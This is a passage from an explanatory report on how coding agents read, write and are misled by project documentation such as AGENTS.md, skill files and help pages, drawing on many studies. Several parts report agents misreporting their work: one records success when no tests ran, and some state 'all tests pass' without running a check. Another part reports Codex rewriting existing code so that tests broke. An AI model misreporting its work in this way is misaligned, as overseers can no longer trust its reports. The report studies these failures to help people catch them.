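For two of the projects, the wiki was generated automatically and was roughly 10 and 18 times as long as the AGENTS.md, yet it brought no visible benefit. But the experiment could easily have missed a benefit. Khatri estimates that it would have detected even a 30-point effect only 57% of the time, and that detecting a 10-point effect would take about 120 to 200 tasks. The runs in which an agent failed only a few tests are more informative. Those failures usually came from a poor design choice or a programming error, which more facts about the project would not have fixed.

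A one-line warning in the AGENTS.md of a project called opshin did seem to change how an agent worked. It says that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 3.67 times per attempt without the file and 2.44 times with the file in its prompt. The average attempt also took less time with the file, 2,066 seconds instead of 2,689. Khatri noticed this only after the experiment, in results from five tasks. Codex showed no such saving.

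In *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a clearer gain in speed. They had Codex redo 124 small changes from ten projects, with and without the project's AGENTS.md. With the file, the median time fell 28.64%, from 98.57 to 70.34 seconds, and the median amount of text the model produced fell 16.58%. They looked at 50 of the changes to rule out empty or trivial ones, but did not measure whether the changes were correct. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* also cites an evaluation in which rules files did raise task success.

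The studies disagree about cost, which might be because their methods differ. Lulla and colleagues chose projects whose files covered conventions and architecture, and limited tasks to changes of at most 100 lines. They measured time and tokens instead of money, and found that the median amount of text the model read rose slightly. Khatri suggests that the earlier studies disagree because each used a different family of agent, but Gloaguen and colleagues also tested Codex.

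The evidence therefore best supports using an instruction file for a few facts and commands that an agent would otherwise be slow to find. Some rules don't need to be in prose. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* reports that ContextCov, a system that turns rules in AGENTS.md into automatic checks, reached 88.3% compliance, compared with 67.0% when the same rules were only in the prompt. Osmani, in *Stop Using /init for AGENTS.md*, would replace the single generated file with smaller ones in each folder, kept up to date automatically. Agents would then read less irrelevant material, but someone would still have to check the automatic updates.

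All these experiments gave the agent a self-contained task, so they don't test the strongest reason for letting agents write documentation, which is to hand over unfinished work. An agent that resumes a half-built refund feature, for example, needs to know what is missing.

### Skills that agents write for themselves

Good skill files can help agents a great deal. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and agent software on 87 tasks, from software engineering to finance. Skill files based on human expertise raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. In software engineering, the gain was 11.6 percentage points.

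For three of the combinations, they also tested skills that the agents wrote. In one session, the agent read the task and wrote one or more skills without solving it. In a fresh session, the agent then attempted the task with only those skills.

| Agent and model | No skills | Agent's own skills | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
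| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

All three did worse with their own skills than with none. The size of the loss is uncertain, since *SoK* (2026), a survey, reports an average loss of only 1.3 points for other agents on an earlier edition of the benchmark. The cause is also partly unclear. Li and colleagues examined a few transcripts, chosen for their extreme results, and found that Codex and Gemini usually didn't open the skills. In those cases, the skills' content can't have caused the failure.

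When an agent did use its own skill, it could inherit a mistake. One task was to calculate an object's mass from a 3D scan. The first session noted as a "critical gotcha" that the coordinates were in millimetres, and wrote a script to convert them. In both attempts, the next session ran the script without questioning it and submitted a mass that was wrong by a factor of a thousand. The human-written skill warned against assuming millimetres. Ten days after the runs, the benchmark's maintainers changed the test to accept the millimetre reading as well, so the unit may have been ambiguous. Even so, the agent had recorded an assumption as a warning, and the wording gave the next session no reason to check it.

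The experiment made agents write the procedure before they had carried it out. A skill written after a successful run would be based on at least one success, although the agent might still record an accidental detail as a necessary step. Longer skills did not help more. Tasks with the shortest curated skills gained 19.0 points, while those with the longest gained 0.7, though the longest group had only five tasks. In a large collection, the agent also has to choose which skills to use. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) found that good skills helped substantially less when agents had to pick them out from among distracting ones.

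### Documentation for users

Documentation for a product's users needs knowledge that the code doesn't contain, such as what the reader is trying to do. *DOGBENCH* (Liu, Silva and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents on 292 cases from open-source projects. Each agent received either a code change or a report of a gap in the documentation, and had to decide whether the documentation needed an update and, if so, write it. An update was needed in 205 cases, and the correct response in the other 87 was to change nothing. The best agent scored 47.3 on the 117 cases kept for the main test, where a score of 100 means meeting every requirement. No human writers took the test for comparison.

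The researchers also audited 1,267 submissions. Of these, 45.5% left out something the reader needed to complete the task, such as a step or a way to recover from an error, and 36.6% made a false statement about how a real feature behaves. Only 6.1% invented something, such as a command that doesn't exist. In one example of a false statement about a real feature, an agent wrote that version 4 of Helm, a tool for installing software on servers, uses a new method by default. That is true for new installations, but those carried over from version 3 keep the old method unless the user switches. A reviewer who only checks that the feature exists would miss this kind of error.

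In 30.1% of the submissions, the transcript showed that the agent stopped looking after it found one plausible page to edit. This left a related page out of date or inconsistent with the edited one in 13.3% of all submissions. An agent that reads the project's documentation in the next session can then find two conflicting accounts.

Agents also wrote updates that weren't needed. The seven agents correctly declined between 28.6% and 85.7% of unnecessary updates. Some agents made the opposite mistake and skipped updates that were needed. They searched the existing documentation for a feature, found nothing, and concluded that the project had left it out on purpose. The feature therefore stayed undocumented, and the next agent could draw the same conclusion.

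These figures are somewhat uncertain because language models wrote the marking criteria and did most of the scoring, and each agent attempted each case only once. Humans checked only part of this work, though in one check the scoring model's verdicts matched the human ones on 93.9% of 330 criteria. Some cases counted as needing no update only because nobody had made one within 90 days. Two of the paper's authors work for Promptless, which sells documentation agents.

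### Drafts that people review

Amazon has tried having agents draft documentation for people to approve. Masoero (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, reports on a 43-day pilot in the support queue of a service for analysing experiments. When a customer's question arrived, an agent drafted an answer from the documentation alone. An engineer resolved the question as usual. A second agent compared the two answers and recorded a gap if the engineer had supplied something the documentation lacked. Another agent then drafted a correction, which a person had to approve before it went into the documentation.

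The most useful feature of this design is that corrections come from engineers, who can supply facts missing from the documentation. In one case, the agent offered plausible reasons why a customer's analysis had disappeared, but the engineer knew that maintenance had reset the machine and that the restarted job had hit an undocumented time limit.

The pilot covered 499 questions and revealed 92 gaps in the documentation, over 90% of which were missing information rather than outdated text. To test the repairs, Masoero had the agent answer 35 of the original questions again with the corrected documentation. Without being told which answer was newer, a panel of language models preferred the new one in 71.4% of cases (95% interval 54.9% to 83.7%), and a human check gave a similar result. Because these questions had exposed the gaps, the result doesn't show how much the repairs would help with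 new questions. A separate agent watched for code changes that made documentation outdated, but it recorded no gaps during the pilot.

Each draft took less than five minutes. Masoero did not measure how long people spent reviewing the drafts, and says it remains unclear whether the system saves effort overall. The same question applies to Karpathy's estimate, because somebody still has to check whether a page is right even if writing it takes almost no effort. The pilot's scores aren't comparable with those in DOGBENCH because the tasks and judges were different.

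### Dividing the work

For the invented online shop, the evidence supports a division of this kind:

| Document | Role of agents | Role of people | Worth writing down |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGENTS.md | Propose single lines | Approve every line | Commands and conventions that are hard to find in the code |
| Working notes | Write freely during a job | Delete them when the job is over | What is finished, what remains, and the evidence for both |
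| Skill files | Draft one after the procedure has worked | Try it before sharing it | The steps, and the cases where they don't apply |
| Help pages for customers | Draft changes and list the other pages affected | Check them against how the shop really works | What a customer needs to complete a task |

AGENTS.md gets the strictest treatment because a line there affects every later session. The working notes can be temporary, which fits Wang and colleagues' finding that temporary guidance did best on average. Before deleting the notes, someone should decide whether any line belongs in a permanent document, and check that line before copying it there.

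The division also creates two problems, though short documents help with both. If approval takes days, agents will keep rediscovering the same facts in the meantime, and people who have to approve too many lines may stop reading them.

### A note that a later reader can check

Suppose an agent at the shop discovers that the tests are slow and leaves this note:

```
The full test suite takes too long. Run only the refund tests.
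```

A later agent can obey this or ignore it, but has no simple way to check it. Someone may have made the tests faster since, and the agent may be about to change code that the refund tests don't cover. The same discovery could have produced this note:

```
Claim: The full test suite takes about 22 minutes.
       The refund tests take under a minute.
Shown by (on the build server):
  time pnpm test           412 passed, 22 min 10 s
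  time pnpm test refunds    14 passed, 41 s
Code version: commit 3f9a1c2
Date: 2 October 2026
Author: Codex, session 118. No person has reviewed this.
```

The note now makes a claim that could be shown to be false, which is hardly possible with "too long." It also leaves out the advice to run only the refund tests. That was sensible for the agent that wrote the first note, because it was working on refunds, but it isn't a rule for everyone.

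The command lets a reader repeat the observation and judge whether it supports the claim. If the shop has 30 refund tests and the second command ran 14, the reader can see that it left some out. An agent's bare statement that it ran the tests is weaker evidence. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* cites a study in which some agents wrote "all tests pass" without running a matching check. An agent could also misreport the output in this note, but rerunning the command would expose that.

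The code version identifies the code that the agent observed. This command lists the files that have changed since:

```
git diff --stat 3f9a1c2 HEAD
```

If the list includes tests or code the tests rely on, the timings need rechecking. The comparison works only if the agent committed its changes before running the tests; otherwise the commit contains different code from what was tested. A program can do a similar check automatically. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* mentions a map of project knowledge that includes a hash of its source (a short code computed from the content). If the source changes, its hash no longer matches the one in the map.

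The date helps account for changes that the code version doesn't record, such as a slower server or a change in an outside service. For example, a note that react-codeshift was missing from the registry would have become wrong on 14 January 2026 without any change to the project's code.

The author field leads to the transcript, where a reader can see what the agent did before it wrote the note. If the note proves wrong, the reader can look for other claims from session 118. The field also shows when two notes that agree come from the same session.

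A note with five fields is too long for AGENTS.md, which loads in every session. That file could instead hold one line with the two timings and a link to the full note. None of the studies above tested whether notes in this form reduce errors, so the only reason to use them is that they make checking easier.

For a claim about what the software should do, such as the shop's rounding rule, no command is enough, and the "shown by" field has to name a decision by someone with the authority to make it. An honest version of the original note would have read:

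```
Claim: Partial refunds should round down to whole cents.
Shown by: nothing. The agent chose this; the owner has not confirmed it.
```

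## Finding where the documents and the code disagree

Documentation drift, the growing disagreement between a document and the code it describes, can happen without anyone writing anything false. For example, a correct line that names a folder becomes wrong when somebody renames the folder without updating the line. Simple scripts can find many such lines, but scripts alone can't determine whether to change the document or the code.

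### Outdated, never true, or missing

Many wrong statements in documentation used to be true. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) describes two recent cases. The database company Supabase moved its dashboard to version 19 of React, a library for building web pages. For 13 days afterwards, a skill file still told agents that the dashboard used React 18 and that they should skip React 19 patterns. In the repository of OpenAI's Codex, an AGENTS.md file told agents for 24 days to update a document that no longer existed. In such cases, the project's history contains the evidence, which is the commit that made the line false.

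Other statements, like the instruction to run react-codeshift, were wrong from the start. Comparing old and new versions of the code doesn't reveal these errors because no change to the code caused them.

The software may also do something that no document mentions. For example, the invented shop's code might refuse refunds on gift-wrapped orders, though nobody wrote that down. Checking the documents line by line won't reveal this, so the search has to start from the code. Undocumented behavior may be the most common kind of disagreement, as it was in Amazon's pilot.

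### How common drift is

Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, looked for outdated names in the instruction files of 356 public repositories, drawn at random from 4,420. They used DOCER, an existing program for checking README files and wikis. It extracts everything in a file that looks like a name from the code, such as a function or a path, and searches for it in two versions of the code, the one from when the instruction file was first committed and the current one. A name counts as stale if it appears in the first version but not in the current one.

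DOCER flagged 230 of 18,048 names (1.3%). These appeared in 82 repositories, or 23.0% of the sample (95% interval 18.8% to 27.2%). At least half of those repositories had only one flagged name, and the highest count was 20. In one project, CLAUDE.md mentioned a function, `runDAGs`, that had apparently been renamed during a rewrite.

One of the researchers inspected 50 of these flags and judged 32 to be genuine errors, 12 to be false alarms and 6 to be unclear. The false alarms were mostly ordinary words that had once happened to occur in the code. They raise the 23.0% figure, but the errors that DOCER misses lower it. DOCER misses names that people added to the instruction file later, and it discards any name that the code never contained, so it would miss an invented name. It also can't assess a sentence that contains no name from the code. Treude and Baltes present the figure as a sign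 that such checks work, and don't claim that it measures how common drift is.

*Documentation Drift in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (De Michele and Tantithamthavorn, 2026) analysed 29,669 pull requests in which agents changed code. In 63.2% of them, the agent changed no documentation file. The share was lower for new features (55.2%) than for refactoring (77.5%), which reorganises code without changing what it does.

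The 63.2% is not an error rate, because it includes pull requests that needed no documentation change, such as one that makes the shop's refund code faster. A pull request that shortens the returns period and adds a line to the change log counts as documented, even if the help page still gives the old period. The method also doesn't count comments inside code files or documentation on outside websites. De Michele and Tantithamthavorn had no comparable data on human developers, so the figure can't show that agents neglect documentation more than people do.

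Gaps in documentation tended to last. When an agent changed a code file without changing any documentation, a later pull request changed that file and some documentation together within 90 days in 24.0% of cases. For files that an agent had changed along with documentation, the figure was 48.2%. Part of this difference arose because some projects document more than others, but a smaller difference remained within single repositories.

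All of this comes from AIDev, a public collection of agents' pull requests that ends on 4 August 2025. Gao and Chen used the same collection and found that when agents changed code and documentation in separate commits, the code usually came first. This fits well with the 63.2% but doesn't independently confirm it, because both studies drew on the same collection. The collection is also more than a year old, and Codex supplied about two thirds of the pull requests behind the 63.2%.

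### What a stale line does to an agent's work

None of these counts shows whether an outdated line matters to an agent that reads it. For Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026), in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, the question was what happens when agents do ordinary repairs with a real stale line in front of them. They found three such lines in active repositories:

- a test command in pyflow, a program that analyses Python code
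- the location of a piece of code in cog, a tool for packaging machine-learning models
- a procedure for adding a component in aghub, a project written in the language Rust

Each line had been correct until the code changed. People had since edited the three files 2, 13 and 4 times without fixing the outdated line in each, so a recent edit does not guarantee that the rest of the file is current.

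In pyflow, AGENTS.md gives `pytest tests/ifds` as the command for one group of tests. In July 2026 those tests moved to the folder `tests/analysis/ifds`. The researchers put a small bug into the code by reversing a condition, which made one test fail, and asked Claude Sonnet 5.5, running in Claude Code, to fix it. The agent found and repaired the bug with a search, a read and an edit. It then checked its repair with a command of this form:

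```
pytest tests/ifds | tail -5
```

The second part, `tail -5`, shows only the last five lines of output. Since the folder no longer existed, pytest ran no tests and exited with an error. But a shell normally reports only whether the last command in such a chain succeeded, and `tail` had, so Claude Code recorded a success even though the output showed that no tests had run. The agent needed two more attempts to test its repair. It used six tool calls, compared with four when the line was correct and five when there was no line.

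The full experiment used 22 seeded bugs and two models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The agents worked on each bug with the line left stale, corrected, or removed, and repeated each combination five to seven times, for a total of 732 runs.

| Line | Version | Runs that used the old path | Bugs fixed | Tool calls per run, Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test command | Stale | 78 of 80 | 79 of 80 | 7.8 |
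| | Corrected | 0 of 80 | 79 of 80 | 5.8 |
| | Removed | 1 of 80 | 79 of 80 | 7.8 |
| Procedure | Stale | 55 of 80 | 79 of 80 | 7.9 |
| | Corrected | 0 of 80 | 77 of 80 | 6.8 |
| | Removed | 20 of 80 | 79 of 80 | 7.8 |
| Location | Stale | 0 of 84 | 84 of 84 | 5.3 |
| | Corrected | 0 of 84 | 84 of 84 | 5.5 |
| | Removed | 0 of 84 | 84 of 84 | 5.3 |

Agents used a stale line when their task led them to it. In pyflow, agents ran the tests at the end of every repair, so nearly every run used the outdated command. No task in cog needed the file whose location was documented wrongly, and no agent looked for it. In aghub, whether agents followed the stale line depended mostly on the bug report. Both models almost always searched the old folder when the report named only the general area, and did so less often when it named the faulty function, though Sonnet still searched there in 12 of 20 runs.

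The stale lines had no visible effect on whether agents fixed the bug. The clearest difference was in tool calls: Sonnet made about two more per run when the test command was stale. That result is tentative because it doesn't hold up after correcting for the number of comparisons. Haiku's runs varied too much to show any difference.

The false success is more worrying than the two extra calls. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the stale command, the first check after the repair ran no tests. The agents noticed and tried again, and the researchers ran the original tests at the end. An agent that stopped after the first check could have reported its repair as tested when no tests had run.

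No run repaired the instruction file, so the repair rate in the earlier model of how wrong lines accumulate was zero for these sessions. No final reply suggested repairing the file either. Of the 133 runs that used an old path, 130 later found the current one, but only 21 told the user about the mismatch. Sonnet usually mentioned the dead command at the end if it encountered it while checking its bug fix, but never if it encountered it earlier, while reproducing the bug. The agents did nothing wrong by leaving the file alone, since their task was to fix a bug.

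The study covers three lines, two models from one company and one agent program, so its percentages don't apply to other projects. It does give a reason to check test commands first, because most tasks use them.

### When an instruction and the code conflict

An outdated convention, unlike a dead path, may not produce an error. For example, if the project has moved to a logging library but AGENTS.md still has an instruction to report progress with `print`, new code that uses `print` will run without errors.

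The earlier figure of about 90% for agents following out-of-date instruction files comes from an experiment of this kind. Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file prescribed one convention and all the existing code used another. They then had Claude Code (with Sonnet 5.5) and Codex (with GPT-6 Sol) add a feature to each project. They tested every pair of conventions both ways round, swapping which one the file prescribed and which one the code used, so a model's preference for one convention could not explain the result. Agents followed the file in 649 of 720 choices (90.1%) and the code in 4.2%.

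Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but still usually followed the file. Codex mentioned the conflict in 2 of 80. In 20 runs, Codex rewrote existing code to match the file, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those.

Xu and Wu attribute this to how each text reaches the model. The agent's software presents the instruction file as an instruction. Code arrives as the result of a tool call, and developers train models to give tool results less authority so that text planted in a web page can't take control of an agent. To test a remedy, they told agents, in a sentence added to the user's own instruction file, to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" and to report each inconsistency. Agents then followed the code in 91.4% of choices, reported conflicts in all 160 runs and stopped rewriting existing files.

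That result fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because an agent that obeys clear instructions for any reason would have done the same. The remedy also assumes that the file is outdated, rather than the code. If a team has just adopted a new convention and hasn't converted its old code yet, its repository looks much the same, and the added sentence would make agents keep writing in the old style.

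Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, tested how a bad engineering standard affects the code agents write. In 39 trials, agents followed the written standard every time it contradicted the existing code. They did so even when the standard called for plainly worse code. For example, one standard called for dividing money as floating-point numbers, which can introduce rounding errors, while the existing code counted whole cents. In another test with ten trials per condition, agents chose the better form 100% of the time with a correct standard, 33% with no standard, and 0% with a wrong one.

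Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that deleting an out-of-date standard is better than leaving it in place. But deleting the line that gave the test command in pyflow saved Sonnet no tool calls, because the agent then had to work out how to run the tests. In both studies, a corrected line did better than no line. Deletion is a reasonable stopgap for a convention that nobody has time to rewrite, but not for a command that every task needs.

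### Checks, starting with the cheapest

#### Look up every path and name

All three of the lines that Mehtiyev and colleagues studied named a path that no longer existed, which a few lines of shell script can detect:

```
grep -oE '[A-Za-z0-9_.-]+(/[A-Za-z0-9_.-]+)+' AGENTS.md | sort -u |
while read -r p; do [ -e "$p" ] || echo "missing: $p"; done
```

The first line lists everything in AGENTS.md that looks like a path, and the second prints the ones that don't exist. The second line will also print web addresses and phrases such as "and/or", so somebody has to read the results. A missing path can be legitimate, for example when the document tells agents to create the file.

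To check the names of functions and settings, a reviewer can instead search the code with `git grep`. It helps to search both the current code and the version from when the document first appeared, as Treude and Baltes did. A name found only in the older version is probably outdated. A name found in neither may be invented, so it is worth checking, although their procedure would discard it. Neither search shows whether what the document says about a name is true. For example, a document may correctly name the function `approve_refund` but give an outdated amount for triggering it.

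It also helps to know which documents a code change might affect. Bernstein, a program for running coding agents, keeps a table for this purpose. These four rows, shortened, come from Bernstein's *Docs drift playbook*:

| Document | Source in the code | Sign of drift | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| `README.md` | List of commands, registry of supported agents, package settings | A new command, or a supported agent added or removed | Edit by hand |
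| `AGENTS.md` | Layout of the source folders | A new top-level package or module | Regenerate with a script |
| `task-budgets.md` | `budget_countdown.py` | A renamed budget function | Edit by hand |
| `BENCHMARKS.md` | Benchmark code | A new benchmark or a changed method | Regenerate, or edit by hand |

An agent that changes `budget_countdown.py` can look up the file in the table and learn which page to reread. The automatic check is much weaker. By default, it confirms only that the source file named in each row still exists, so it would miss a changed rule inside that file. A separate step checks that AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md and three other generated outputs agree with one another, but it would miss a mistake they all share. The table itself can also go out of date.

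A project could also compare each pull request with such a table and flag any change to a source file whose document stayed the same. De Michele and Tantithamthavorn counted something similar, but this check would cover only documents with a known connection to the code. Many of the flagged changes would still be harmless.

#### Run every command and example

A command can exist and do nothing useful, as the one in pyflow did, so finishing without an error isn't enough. A test command's output should show how many tests ran, and the number should be plausible. A build should produce a new file, and an example request to the shop should return the reply printed beside it.

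One setting prevents part of the pyflow problem:

```
set -o pipefail
pytest tests/analysis/ifds | tail -5
```

With `pipefail`, the shell reports a failure if any command in the chain fails. But it can't recover an error message that the agent has discarded, as Haiku did in 16 of its 38 runs on the stale path. Mehtiyev and colleagues therefore also suggest that agents treat "no tests ran" as a failure, and that the software that loads an instruction file flag any paths in it that don't exist. They did not test any of these safeguards.

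Running the examples also catches changes that a search for names can miss. *DocSync* (Badrinarayan and Parthasarathy, 2026) classifies drift by separating changes to how a function is called from changes to what it does. If a function now needs an extra argument, the old example fails. If it used to take a waiting time in seconds and now takes milliseconds, the example may run without an error but wait for far too short a time. Only somebody who compares the result with the documentation will notice.

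#### Test interfaces against their descriptions

A schema is a machine-readable description of what an interface accepts and returns. The shop's schema might require every refund request to contain an order number and a positive amount, and every reply to contain the amount refunded. A program can generate hundreds of requests that fit the schema and check that each reply fits too. These checks find missing fields, wrong types and crashes on valid input. They won't find the rounding error, because 6.66 and 6.67 both fit the schema.

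To test meaning as well as form, someone has to state a property, which is something that should hold for every valid input. One property for the shop is that refunds on an order never add up to more than the customer paid. Property-based testing checks such a statement on many generated inputs. In symbols, it samples inputs *x* to look for an exception to

*pre*(*x*) ⇒ *P*(*x*, *f*(*x*))

Here *pre*(*x*) means that *x* is a valid input, *f*(*x*) is the program's output, and *P* is the property. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a function that sorts a list. The test generates random lists and checks that each result is in order. That property is incomplete because a function that loses some of the numbers would still pass. The test would catch this error if it also checked a second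 property, that the result contains the same numbers as the input.

An agent can take such properties from the documentation. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, had an agent do this for 100 Python packages. They told it to test only properties that it could base on the code's documentation, its comments or the way other code uses it. The agent wrote and ran the tests, discarded failures that it considered false alarms and reported the rest. For example, one function should have split a collection into chunks that add up to the original, but it returned the first chunk over and over.

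The agent produced 984 reports at an average cost of $5.56. The researchers reviewed 50 of them and judged 56% to be real bugs (95% interval 42% to 70%) and 32% to be worth reporting to the maintainers. They estimate the cost of finding a real bug at $9.93, not counting the time people need to sort the reports. The sample excluded the fifth of reports that a model had ranked lowest, so the share of real bugs across all reports may be lower.

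Naziri and colleagues later tried the same agent on ten larger programs, including databases and compilers. In 78% of the agent's tests, the documentation stated the property being tested. The researchers filed 180 bug reports, 44 of which duplicated other people's reports. Maintainers had confirmed 65 of the remaining 136 and rejected 3, and the rest were still unanswered. These are good results for a method that needs little besides the program and its documentation. But the documentation of established software such as PostgreSQL has had many human readers. If an agent wrote a project's documentation by reading the code, tests based on that documentation will mostly confirm what the code already does.

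#### Describe the code afresh and compare

The checks so far start from something already written, so they can easily miss behaviour that no document mentions. *AGENT GYM* (Ghiasnezhad Omran, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) proposes starting from the finished system instead. A language model acting as an auditor inspects the system, including its code, prompts and records of sample runs, and writes a plain note describing what it does. Someone then compares the note with the specification. The researchers call the difference the "Spec-to-Note Gap".

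For the shop, the comparison might look like this:

| Specification | Fresh description | What the difference may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Returns within 30 days of delivery | Refuses returns more than 30 days after the order | The builder misread the rule |
| Refund goes to the card that paid | Refund goes to the card that paid | No difference found |
| (nothing) | Refuses refunds on gift-wrapped orders | Undocumented behaviour |

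A shop owner who can't read code can still spot the mistake in the first row of this table. Ghiasnezhad Omran and colleagues see this as an advantage of the method, because experts in a business can comment on a plain-language description.

They didn't test the idea, and they leave open how to measure whether the auditor's description is accurate. It may be inaccurate, since agents in DOGBENCH often misdescribed real features. Each difference in the table therefore needs to be checked by reading the code or running the software. A row without a difference proves little, because the auditor may have misread the code in the same way as the builder. The auditor should work without the project's existing notes and, if possible, without the comments in the code, or it may repeat their claims. This check also takes the most effort, because somebody has to read the result.

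### Deciding which side is wrong

Even people who know what they are looking for find this hard. Two researchers in the Python study judged the 50 bug reports separately before discussing them. Their agreement was weak, at 0.31 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

One of the reports was about `easter()`, a function in the package python-dateutil that calculates the date of Easter. The agent tested whether the date always falls on a Sunday, and for one calendar setting it didn't. The maintainers replied that the function was working as intended. With that setting it returns a date in the older Julian calendar, while Python calculates weekdays in the modern one. They agreed that this was confusing, so only the explanation needed work.

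The agent had also wrongly objected to an Orthodox Easter date in May because it assumed Easter can't fall later than April. Orthodox Easter can fall in May, as it did in 2024. The agent had checked the code against its own rule, which wasn't in the documentation. Its suggested fix would have broken working code by making the function reject such dates.

A better starting point is to ask whether the line describes the code or prescribes something. Where the wording leaves this open, Git can show which side changed last:

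```
git log --oneline -- AGENTS.md
git log --oneline -- tests/ifds
```

For pyflow, the newest entry in the second list would be the commit that moved the tests. A deliberate move like this settles the matter, and the document should change. But the newer side isn't always right, because the latest change to the code may be the mistake. What counts is whether somebody with the authority to decide wanted the change. In the shop, that leads to different answers:

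| Disagreement | What the history shows | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| AGENTS.md names a test folder that has gone | A commit moved the folder on purpose | The document |
| The policy counts 30 days from delivery, the code from the order | The owner wrote the policy, and nobody decided to change it | The code |
| The code rounds down, and no policy mentions rounding | An agent chose this | Nothing, until the owner decides |
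| The help page promises free returns, the code charges for them | The owner approved the charge last month | The document |

The number of places that agree is a poor guide to which version to keep, as the spread of the rounding rule showed. How customers and other programs use the software can be better evidence. If the shop's accounts already depend on rounding down, changing that may cause trouble even if nobody ever decided to round down, and the owner should know this before choosing.

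### Letting an agent update the document

Once a check has found a disagreement, the easiest remedy is to have an agent rewrite the document to match the code. Badrinarayan and Parthasarathy built DocSync to do this. It gives a model the new code, the old documentation and a list of the functions and their arguments, and the model drafts an update. A critic, also a model, compares the draft with the code. If the critic rejects the draft, DocSync adds the critic's feedback to the prompt and the first model writes another, until the critic accepts a draft or the attempts run out.

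No step in DocSync checks whether the code is right. Suppose the shop's builder wrongly counted the 30 days from the order. DocSync's critic would accept the sentence "You can return an item within 30 days of your order", because it matches the code, and would reject the true policy. After the update, the code, its test and the help page would all agree, leaving no disagreement to expose the bug. A customer who complained would get a link to the help page, and any later attempt to fix the code would look like a violation.

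The evaluation of DocSync could not have revealed this problem. It used 32 short descriptions of Python functions and made each one "stale" by cutting everything after the first sentence. The old text was incomplete but never false, and the code was always right. A judging model gave DocSync's updates an average of 3.44 out of 5, compared with 1.91 for an older model. The first drafts already scored 3.25, so the critic added little. DocSync also reproduced the correct first sentence in 96.9% of cases, but that sentence was in its prompt. The remaining errors included invented arguments and error conditions, which a later agent could mistake for real ones.

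Changing the code to match the document is no safer as a general rule, as the broken tests in Codex's 17 runs show. But tests can expose a bad change to the code, while a document that accurately describes a bug passes every check against that code.

Agents can still do much of the work. They can correct a path when the history shows where the folder went, and Mehtiyev and colleagues found that a one-line correction of this sort was enough to stop agents from using the old path. For conventions, a project could add an instruction like this to AGENTS.md:

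```
If this file and the existing code disagree, change neither of them.
Write new code like the code around it, and report the conflict.
```

Xu and Wu tested a sentence close to this one, but nobody has tested this exact wording. A team that is changing its conventions would need to reverse the second line. The instruction also doesn't suit requirements such as the 30 days, where copying the existing code would spread the bug. In those cases, the agent should quote both versions to the owner and wait for an answer before editing either.

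## Stating what the software must do

Once the shop's owner has settled a disagreement, somebody has to write down the decision so that later checks can use it. Tests, reviews and proofs compare the program with some statement of correct behaviour, so they can't catch a fault that the statement allows.

### From what people want to what the program does

People want software for its effects outside the computer. The shop's owner wants customers to get their money back, but the software can only read a delivery date from the courier and send an order to the payment provider. In the 1990s, Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson worked out how to connect what people want with what software can do. In their terms, a requirement is a condition in the world that the software's customer wants. A specification covers only what the software does at its interface with the world, so that programmers can build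 it without knowing anything more about that world. Connecting the specification to the requirement takes assumptions about how the world behaves regardless of what the software does.

Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, write Zave and Jackson's condition for correct development as

*S* ∧ *W* ⊨ *R* and *P* ⊨ *S*

*R* is the requirement, *S* the specification, *W* the assumptions about the world and *P* the program. The sign ∧ means "and", and ⊨ means that whatever satisfies the left side also satisfies the right. The program must do what the specification requires, and doing so must give people what they wanted if the world matches the assumptions.

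The assumptions matter as much as the rest. *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) gives the example of a lift. A sensor switches on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below a floor, and the car rises another 8 inches after the motor stops. A program that stops the motor when the sensor switches on will halt the car a quarter of an inch below the floor. If worn brakes let the car rise 12 inches instead, it will stop almost four inches too high, even though the program met its specification.

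### Four gaps

Sion and April name four places where this chain can break. The examples here come from the invented shop:

| Gap | Lies between | Example | What can narrow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | What people want and the specification | The text omits gift-wrapped orders | A person reads and approves the text |
| Conformance | The specification and the program | The program counts 30 days from the order, not from delivery | Checks against the specification |
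| Evaluation | The tests the builder can see and the specification | The tests try only days 10 and 60, so a 40-day limit passes | Tests that the builder can't see |
| Model | The assumed and the real environment | The courier reports the dispatch date as the delivery date | Evidence from real use |

Checking the program against the specification can close only the conformance gap. If the courier's dates are wrong, the shop's program can pass every such check and still refuse customers who returned their items in time.

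Sion and April measure the evaluation gap by subtracting the share of programs that pass a hidden set of tests from the share that pass the visible set. If 95% pass the visible tests and 80% pass the hidden ones, the gap is 15 percentage points. Visible tests can also contradict the specification. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes a system that looks for such contradictions before coding starts. One agent writes an executable specification from the task description and the existing code, without seeing the tests. The system then tries to prove that any program that meets this specification must fail a test. A proof shows that the test and the generated specification conflict, but someone still has to find out which is wrong.

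### A store that did not keep its clients' data

A key–value store saves each piece of data (the value) under a name (the key) and returns it when a client program requests it by that name. In *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems*, Liu, Krentsel and colleagues (2026) had agents write complete stores to match a specification, then test and revise them over many rounds. After about 12 rounds without progress, the system reported a store that handled about six times as many requests per second.

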